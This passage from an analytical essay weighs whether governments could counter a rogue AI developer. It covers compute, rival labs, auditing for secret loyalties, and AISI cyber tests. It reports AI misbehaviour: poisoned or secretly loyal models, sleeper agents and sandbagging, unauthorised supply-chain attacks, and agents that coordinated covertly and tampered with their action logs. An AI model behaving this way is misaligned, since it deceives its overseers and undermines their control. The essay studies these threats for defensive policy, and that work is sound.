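Apertus, the Swiss public model that Mozilla's Krikorian praised, is much bigger. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a sixteenth of the California threshold. Auditors can inspect its training data for signs of a secret loyalty, which frontier developers don't let the public do. But Apertus is far too weak to match a rogue developer's planning.

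Neither team was trying to build a frontier model. The most useful result for a state that wanted a counterweight may be staff who now know how to run a large training job on a public supercomputer.

### What the Genesis Mission is for

President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in the order that created it on 24 November 2025. A congressional commission had earlier called for a Manhattan Project for AI, in which the government would fund a race to AGI, but Genesis is a program for using AI in science. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

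The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) sets out a $293 million call for projects on subjects such as fusion, the power grid and new materials. The largest awards are $15 million over three years. By October the program had 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so $293 million would have covered about two days of that spending. The $5 billion in the headline of Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026) would have covered about five weeks. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, has had to answer reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for the program.

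Some of Genesis's work would carry over to a frontier project. The Department of Energy lists teams for evaluating models, coordinating AI agents and "AI self improvement". If the president ordered Genesis to build a frontier model, it would have a core staff but would need far more chips.

### The computers governments own

AI chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It does this by comparing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can do per second with that of an Nvidia H100, which is about $2 \times 10^{15}$.

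The first new Genesis machine, Lux, went live at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026 (Amir 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). According to OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that operates it, Lux has more than 4,000 AMD chips, which together can do $2 \times 10^{19}$ 8-bit operations per second. That is about as many as 10,000 H100s can do.

Two larger machines are due at Argonne. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* announced Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* reported that Equinox was being installed and that Solstice would use the newer Vera Rubin chips instead. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* describes both as "still in early stages of development". The NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons,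 plans two more Vera Rubin machines at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026).

Chip counts also give a rough idea of how long each machine would need to train a model at the California threshold. If a machine with $N$ H100-equivalents runs at a third of its theoretical speed, which is fairly typical of large training runs, then

$$\text{days} = \frac{10^{26}}{N \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 86{,}400} \approx \frac{1.7 \text{ million}}{N}$$

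The table applies this to the main public machines. The conversions are approximate and come from chip counts and manufacturers' specifications.

| Machine | Status in late 2026 | H100-equivalents | Days to reach $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice (US) | Planned | 250,000 or more | 7 or fewer |
| One EU gigafactory | Planned | 100,000 or more | 17 or fewer |
| Aurora (US) | Running | About 50,000 | 35 |
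| El Capitan (US) | Running | About 45,000 | 39 |
| Equinox (US) | In preparation | About 25,000 | 69 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | Running | About 24,000 | 72 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | Running | About 11,000 | 158 |
| Lux (US) | Running | About 10,000 | 174 |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | Running | About 5,400 | 321 |

Aurora and El Capitan would probably do worse than this, because they were designed for scientific simulation. El Capitan is also already used to simulate nuclear weapons. The gigafactories in the European Commission's 2025 plan are large AI computing centres that would each have about 100,000 advanced chips. Europe could train a very large model on one, but only after building it, and companies would expect to use it too.

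Several governments could therefore train a model with $10^{26}$ operations within a few months if they devoted a whole machine to it, but that wouldn't put them near the frontier. The newest models have probably taken several times as many operations, and a developer runs many experiments before it knows what to train. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs. A government without those experimental results might spend ten weeks training on Equinox and get a disappointing model.

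A government can run a strong model on far fewer chips than it needs to train one. Each Lux server has eight chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. Two servers could hold a copy of the open-weight model Kimi K3 with memory left over, so Lux could run about 250 copies, each answering many requests at once. That would be enough for a large investigation. However, Lux's security controls are for export-controlled data rather than classified data, and OLCF reserves half of Lux's computing time for paying partners.

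Buying chips in an emergency would be too slow. Oak Ridge's Lux was ready about thirteen months after it was announced in October 2025, whereas the rogue developer in the earlier hypothetical example needed only 180 days. Governments also have to compete with companies for hardware. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that AI data centres were taking so much hardware that the Top500 list of supercomputers had its fewest new systems in 33 years.

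### Hosting and testing other people's models

The Pentagon runs frontier models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its portal and its classified networks. It can keep using the versions it has, as it did with Claude for months after the ban, but it cannot build their successors. Argonne hosts a range of language models for scientists on its own machines. If these services lost their suppliers, they would still be useful for a while, because the government would have working software, trained users and somewhere to run a replacement.

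The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test companies' models. Neither has announced a frontier model of its own or plans to train one. The British institute can study open-weight models on public computers such as Isambard-AI, but it needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Its staff might well be the first officials to notice that a company's AI had become dangerous, but they would have to rely on another organization's AI to counter it.

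### How much more the companies have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025, covering all the chips each used for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
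| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Aurora, El Capitan and Lux together have about 105,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, or 6% of OpenAI's total. That percentage overstates the government's relative position, because it compares public machines in late 2026 with what OpenAI had almost a year earlier. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and another year of growth at that rate would have taken it to about seven million H100-equivalents.

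Solstice would narrow the gap if it arrived soon. Nvidia's Ian Buck described it as five times as powerful as the entire Top500 list, but he did not specify the numerical precision. The list ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit calculations, and AI chips can do many more operations per second at lower precision, so he was probably comparing speeds at different precisions. On the cautious figure of 250,000, Solstice would have about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

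The five developers do not use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. The September estimates add up to 3.5 million for those three and 6.1 million for all five developers, or 38% of the world total. The 16 million figure assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had about half of them.

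### What ten times the chips would buy

If two sides have the same model, the number of AI workers each can run at once is

$$\text{AI workers} = \frac{\text{chips available to run the model}}{\text{chips needed per worker}}$$

Suppose a rogue developer can use a million H100-equivalents, the state has 100,000, and each supports two AI workers. (The figure of two is invented, but it doesn't affect the comparison.) The developer then has 2 million workers and the state 200,000. If each side checks two million programs for flaws and each program takes one worker two hours, the developer finishes in two hours and the state in twenty.

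Finishing in twenty hours might be good enough for a defender with a few days to spare, but it would be less adequate in a race to find the same flaw. If the state and the rogue lab both search at random, the state has only about a one in eleven chance of finding any particular flaw first. It could improve its odds by asking software companies to check their own products with their own chips.

Ten times as many AI workers do not always finish a job ten times as fast. Suppose an investigation takes the state's AI workers 100 hours, including 20 spent waiting for witnesses to reply. Ten times as many workers would cut the other 80 hours to 8 but would not shorten the wait, so the job would take 28 hours. Research has similar delays when one experiment depends on the result of another.

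The number of AI workers a state could run depends on its model as well as its chips. If the state's model needed five times as many chips per worker, its 200,000 workers would fall to 40,000. A weaker model that needed fewer chips per worker might give the state more workers than the rogue developer, but they would be of little use on problems that none of them could solve.

A developer also can't use all its chips for a coup without people noticing. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion users. Diverting the half that serves users would cut them off, which would be a fairly good warning that something was wrong. Leaders who wanted to stay hidden would have to use only the research half, or at least start with it.

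### Borrowing chips, and taking them back

A state that needed hundreds of thousands of chips quickly would have to use someone else's. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and all but Meta have big businesses renting it out. Their data centres already have power, cooling and staff.

A large government could afford the computing power. Reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 imply a price of about $15,000 per H100-equivalent for a year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another data centre. That works out to nearer $50,000 per H100-equivalent for a year. At these prices, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $125 million to $420 million a month.

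A government might have more trouble finding available chips than paying for them. Rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight. A cloud company would probably have to take capacity from existing customers to serve the government. Most commercial data centres are also not cleared to handle classified information. A contract signed in advance could solve both problems by specifying the sites, the security rules and which customers would lose capacity first.

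One of those customers might be the rogue developer. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A government that suspected one of them could go to those companies, which can cut off access to the machines without the developer's help.

Transferring chips from a rogue developer to the state also narrows the gap from both sides, because the developer loses computing power and the state gains it. Suppose the developer rents 1.2 million H100-equivalents and the state has 100,000, a ratio of twelve to one. If one cloud provider moves 500,000 of them to the state, the developer has 700,000 and the state has 600,000. No government could build data centres with that much computing power in the time an order to transfer it might take.

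This could fail in several ways. The developer might already have copied its model to machines elsewhere. The cloud companies that host the developer might hesitate, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and shutting it down would cost them a great deal of money if the suspicion were wrong. The government would also have to be sure that its own AI services did not run in the same data centres.

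A developer that belongs to a large chip owner would be much harder to stop in this way. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI chips, and SpaceX owns most of the chips its AI division uses. SpaceX also rents computing power to two rivals, Anthropic and Google. Its Colossus 1 data center alone has a quarter as much computing power as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If SpaceX's leaders went rogue, they could weaken two of the companies the state would most want to turn to.

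Spare capacity may shrink too. In an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would have about 80% within five years, leaving much less for a state to borrow from anyone else. Both companies have also shown interest in owning chips, which would reduce the influence of the companies that rent chips to them.

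### The shortage of people

Chips are of little use without people who can train and run frontier models, and governments find it hard to hire such people. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year, while in 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg offered top AI researchers enormous pay packages. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies can pay far more because investors expect them to build superintelligence. He said closing the gap would be "a pretty lengthy process".

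Krueger added that secrecy makes the problem worse. Until about five years earlier, companies had published most of their research, so outside experts understood how the best systems worked. Now even an excellent university researcher hired by a government may never have seen how a frontier developer trains its models. Krueger's first remedy was to regulate the companies more seriously and give independent experts access to information about their data and training methods. This would cost much less than matching the companies' salaries, and it would help officials both notice and respond to a rogue developer.

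The staff shortage affects some plans much more than others. A few dozen good engineers could probably keep an existing model running on public machines. Catching up with a frontier developer's research might take hundreds of people who have recently worked at one, and most would have to leave rival companies that the state also needs as counterweights. AI that does more of the research might eventually make up for the missing staff, but a government would first have to get that AI from a company.

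### Should the state build a frontier model itself?

Supporters of a state-run frontier project can argue that it would avoid most of the difficulties described so far. The government would not have to wait for a company to release its best model, and no supplier could cut off its access. Government auditors could follow the training from the first day, so they would be more likely to find a secret loyalty than if they had to inspect a finished model from a company they suspected. Officials who had trained a frontier model would also be harder to fool about what a company's model could do. The people in charge would answer, at least in principle, to courts and voters.

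The US government could afford to match OpenAI's $50 billion of computing in 2026, which is about 170 times the $293 million Genesis call but only around 5% of the US defence budget. Time is a more serious constraint. A project that had to build its data centres, recruit its staff and repeat years of other people's experiments would take too long if it started only after officials discovered a plot.

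The main objection is that a government project strong enough to defeat any company might pose the same danger it was meant to guard against. It would have the best AI, most of the leading researchers and a huge share of the chips, and its directors would already control an army and a police force. To seize power, a company's leaders would have to overcome the state, an obstacle that a president who controlled the project would not face. Hadshar's warning that a head of state could fill the army with personally loyal AI is especially relevant here, because the same government would train the AI and command the soldiers.

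The danger depends a good deal on whether a government project joins the existing developers or replaces them. Merging the companies into one national project would eliminate the state's other counterweights, and employees could no longer take a warning to a competitor. Adding a public developer would leave the companies in place, but the new developer could weaken them by taking their staff and chips. The government might also be tempted to write rules that favour its own project and hold the others back.

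Another reply is to divide control over the project. The legislature could place its own inspectors in it, and rules could bar any official from copying the weights or changing the model's training alone. These safeguards resemble those Forethought proposes for companies. They may be harder to maintain in a secret military program, where few people know enough to object, and a president could try to suspend them in an emergency. Several countries could also run a project jointly, so that no one leader controlled it. They would need to agree on who could use the model if the suspected developer were based in one of them, and that would probably take time.

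A smaller public project would avoid much of the danger. With about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a government could run vetted models, retrain them for its own purposes and keep a team's skills current, but it would have less than a tenth of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. It could audit a suspect lab and defend networks, but it couldn't keep up with a rogue developer's research. It seems that any project strong enough to keep up would also be strong enough to be a threat itself.

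The government could keep a small AI project permanently and contract with several cloud companies for much more computing capacity, which only a court or the legislature could release. A president could not use the extra chips for a coup without persuading someone outside the executive branch, and the small project would leave private developers with most of their staff. The government would still need a strong model to run on those chips, which would have to come from a rival developer unless an open-weight model were good enough.

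## Whether rivals would help and whether nearly equal AI would be enough

A government with its own small AI project and plenty of rented chips would still need a strong model. The best ones would belong to the rogue developer's competitors, whose leaders might have to decide whether to help before anyone could prove a coup was under way.

### What a rival stands to gain and lose

Self-preservation is probably the best reason to expect rivals to help. Leaders who had seized a government could ban their competitors or take their chips, so a company that stayed neutral might not survive long after the coup. Contracts and the law give weaker reasons. An order under the Defense Production Act could require a company to supply its model, but the company might ignore the order if it expected the government to fall.

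Waiting could still look attractive. If any one of several companies could save them all, each would prefer that another took the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Let $b$ be what each company would lose in a successful coup, $c$ the cost of helping, and $q$ the probability that each of $n$ companies waits. In equilibrium, a company does equally well by helping or waiting:

$$c = b\,q^{\,n-1}$$

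The right-hand side is the company's average loss from waiting, because it loses $b$ only if all the others wait too. The chance that nobody helps is then

$$q^n = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

In this model, if helping would harm a company a fifth as much as a coup would, two companies both wait for the other to help 4% of the time, while five companies all wait 13% of the time. Adding companies therefore makes it more likely that no help comes. But real companies can talk to one another, and a government could avoid most of the problem by asking one of them by name or by signing a contract in advance.

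A company might also be afraid to hand over its best model. Copying the weights to government machines would give foreign spies, or the rogue developer's own AI, another place to steal them from. And if officials were wrong to suspect the other developer, the company would have helped them attack an innocent competitor.

The rogue developer could offer the rival a deal. A promised share of power wouldn't be worth much, since the rogue developer's leaders could break the promise once they had won. Chips or money delivered immediately would be more tempting. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access to frontier AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. A rival's chief executive would be an obvious target.

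Rival leaders may have ambitions of their own. A company that rescued the government could become its only trusted supplier, which would recreate the dependence that worries Cotra. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup stays serious even when several companies have similar AI, because executives at any of them could abuse their position.

Officials might not believe a rival's warning. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so an accusation by one against the other would look like a business tactic unless logs or a witness supported it.

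### What developers have done for governments and one another

From 10 to 13 November, OpenAI let AISI, the British institute, test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). This is encouraging, because a state would need that kind of access in an emergency. But OpenAI was letting officials test its own product, which is much less risky than helping them investigate a competitor.

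Anthropic has helped a competitor directly. Google, which owns a rival frontier developer, was an early partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was helping Google fix flaws in Google's software, and both companies benefit when widely used software is secure. OpenAI and more than 130 other companies have also called for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*.

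In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of the main American developers signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would set up internal controls, work with an outside auditor and have a committee of its board read the results. A committee of independent directors might catch a rogue chief executive. Trump said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but these steps are closer to self-policing, because the accord gives competitors no part in the checking.

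The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 comes closer to a system of shared alerts. Its signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). But on alerts between AI companies, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They did not promise to issue warnings by a deadline. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, SpaceX and the US government did not.

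Developers also promised in Paris to have ways of shutting down their models, including during internal use. These would help in an accident, but the leaders of a rogue developer would control whether they were used. The governments' promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers seems more relevant to a coup, since a departing employee may be the only person able to give a warning.

In none of these cases did one developer stop another from doing something, or even investigate it.

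### How a secret loyalty could reach the substitute

If a rival agreed to help, officials would need to know whether the rogue developer had already tampered with the rival's model. Forethought describes how a secret loyalty could spread inside one company. A chief executive orders the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation then builds the one after it. No human employee needs to know. Chan and colleagues add that misaligned AI could "poison" its successors without such an order.

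To affect a competitor's model, the rogue developer would need some influence over its training. It might bribe an employee, break into the training system or plant material in the data. AISI, which studied planted data with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, says such attacks may be easier than people previously believed. A competitor would also be exposed if it trained its model on the rogue model's answers or used the rogue model to write its training code.

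Some proposals for keeping rivals level have a drawback. If competitors used the leader's internal model for their research, the leader's AI would be helping to build its own counterweights. Competitors would have to check that work carefully, which would take up some of the time they had gained.

The rogue developer would probably find it easier to sabotage the substitute than to make it loyal. Sabotage would only require the substitute to overlook a few suspicious payments or leave a flaw in a piece of code.

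An auditor who can only question a model has to find a situation where the hidden behaviour appears. If it appears in one situation in a million, a thousand random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require roughly three million tests. Choosing the tests well helps a great deal, but a developer with much stronger AI could anticipate more of what the auditor would try. Examining the model's internals and training data depends less on luck, though an auditor with weaker AI may not understand what it finds.

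Most evidence on detection comes from models in which researchers planted the problem themselves, as in the earlier experiment on hidden objectives. Forethought cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. AISI has run an auditing game to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs below its ability. These exercises are useful for comparing methods, but none of them tested auditors against a company with better AI than their own.

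A cooperative rival should be easier to audit than the suspected lab, because it could give inspectors access to its data, code and staff. Inspectors could also audit the rival's model before any emergency and store a verified copy. That copy would gradually fall behind the frontier, so they would have to repeat the audit for new versions.

### Models that fail in the same way

Two substitutes are safer than one only if they make different mistakes. Models from different companies share much of their design, training data and tuning methods, so several of them could have the same flaw, as prue (2025) argued in *AI in Government*.

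Suppose two models each miss a sign of a plot with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two models each miss 20% of signs and their mistakes are independent, 4% of signs are missed by both. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 20%, and the second model adds nothing.

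Nobody has measured this correlation for plots, but models from different companies have misbehaved in similar ways. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that others will install. Mythos 5 did so in one of AISI's own tests and Astra in simulations. Similar tests may have encouraged similar behaviour, so the models' training isn't necessarily the cause.

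Several models might work together against their users. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, though they were supposed to work in isolation, and some tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Those agents all came from one company, and it is less clear that a rival's model would cooperate with a rogue developer's. Still, running the two on separate networks and keeping logs that neither could edit would be simple precautions.

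The post by prue recommends comparing several different models' answers before important decisions, and cites a Pentagon policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two separate plants to be able to make each critical electronic component. This protected the Pentagon against losing a plant, but two plants making the same chip would reproduce the same design fault. A government choosing AI should therefore look for different suppliers that also trained their models differently.

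### A threshold in a simulated network

Even a trustworthy substitute might be slightly weaker than the rogue developer's model. How much this matters depends on whether a small difference in ability leads to a small difference in results. In one test that AISI ran and described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the difference in results was not small.

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find. The models attacked it without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off.

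| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got in, on 9 July 2026. By 28 September, less than three months later, AISI had already published other tests of GPT-6 Astra, which always got in. A rival three months behind might therefore have AI that can't do something the leader's AI does reliably.

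Every step of a long attack has to work, so a modest improvement in a model's reliability at each step can sharply raise its chance of completing the attack. An attack on The Last Ones, an earlier AISI network, has 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't retry would complete all 32 about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 73% of the time. Real models can retry, so these figures are only illustrative.

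Other tests of the same two models found a more gradual difference, with Astra much stronger but Sol still able to solve some challenges. The security company Irregular tested both on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

The two Astra models also differed only in degree. Both always broke into Zero Energy, but the newer one was nearly three times as fast. If a rogue developer had GPT-6.2 Astra and the state had GPT-6 Astra, the state could find the same kind of weakness about a day later. That delay might be acceptable when checking a network in advance, but not during an attack.

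But AISI tested Sol only as an attacker. Sol's failure to break in doesn't mean that it would fail to keep Astra out, which is what a counterweight would have to do. Defenders know their own network and can disconnect machines or cancel passwords. No security team was watching Zero Energy, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A team would have some time to notice an intruder that needs 15 hours, and even the fastest run took more than five hours.

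A setup error also gave the models a head start, so the result is weaker evidence of hacking ability. The error may make the test a more realistic model of a coup, though, because a rogue developer whose model already worked inside government agencies would have a head start too. The models succeeded in all 12 runs, but with so few runs, the true success rate on this one network could be as low as 78%, using a 95% confidence limit.

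### What early access gave defenders

The results of Project Glasswing, whose partners had Mythos before the public did, are more encouraging. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

Software companies appear to have kept finding and fixing flaws at this pace. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said at the launch of its annual report that by November major providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

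Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the attacks exploited a new weakness, which suggests that ordinary security work still stops many of them, even if the defender's model isn't the best. But these attackers were mostly using cheap open models or illegally resold access, and a rogue developer would have a much stronger model.

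The number of disclosures does not show how safe anyone became. Other AI tools may account for part of the increase, and a fix protects only the people who install it. Defenders also have to close many routes because an attacker needs just one. Suppose defenders fix 80% of the flaws in a network at random, and an attack needs three particular flaws in a row. Each route then stays open with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If the network began with 1,000 separate routes, about eight would remain. A stronger attacker might also find routes that the defenders' model could not detect.

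A more serious limitation is that Anthropic chose to share Mythos. A rogue developer would have kept Mythos to itself, and defenders would have had to wait for a rival to release a similar model. In this case the wait would have been fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it reached a similar level in AISI's hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The release came perhaps only a few weeks after Glasswing's partners got Mythos, but 58 days after Anthropic's own staff did. Defenders would then have needed more time to find the flaws and install the fixes.

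The period of danger is therefore longer than the rival's lag:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{wait for a comparable model} + \text{time to find and fix the flaws}$$

If finding and fixing the most important flaws took another two months, the attacker would have had about four months in all. A state could shorten those last two months by having staff and test systems ready, but it could shorten the delay before them only with early access to the rival's model.

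Defenders may also be slower to use a model once they have it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker may not care if its AI crashes a few machines, but an agency that let its AI change a live network could cut off its own services.

Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, because AI can speed up both. They are less hopeful about biology. AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them to each person. A rival with nearly equal AI would therefore probably be more useful against cyberattacks than against a new biological weapon.

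AISI could use Zero Energy to test a slightly weaker defender more directly. It could give GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks to find and fix the network's flaws, then have it monitor the logs while GPT-6 Astra attacks.
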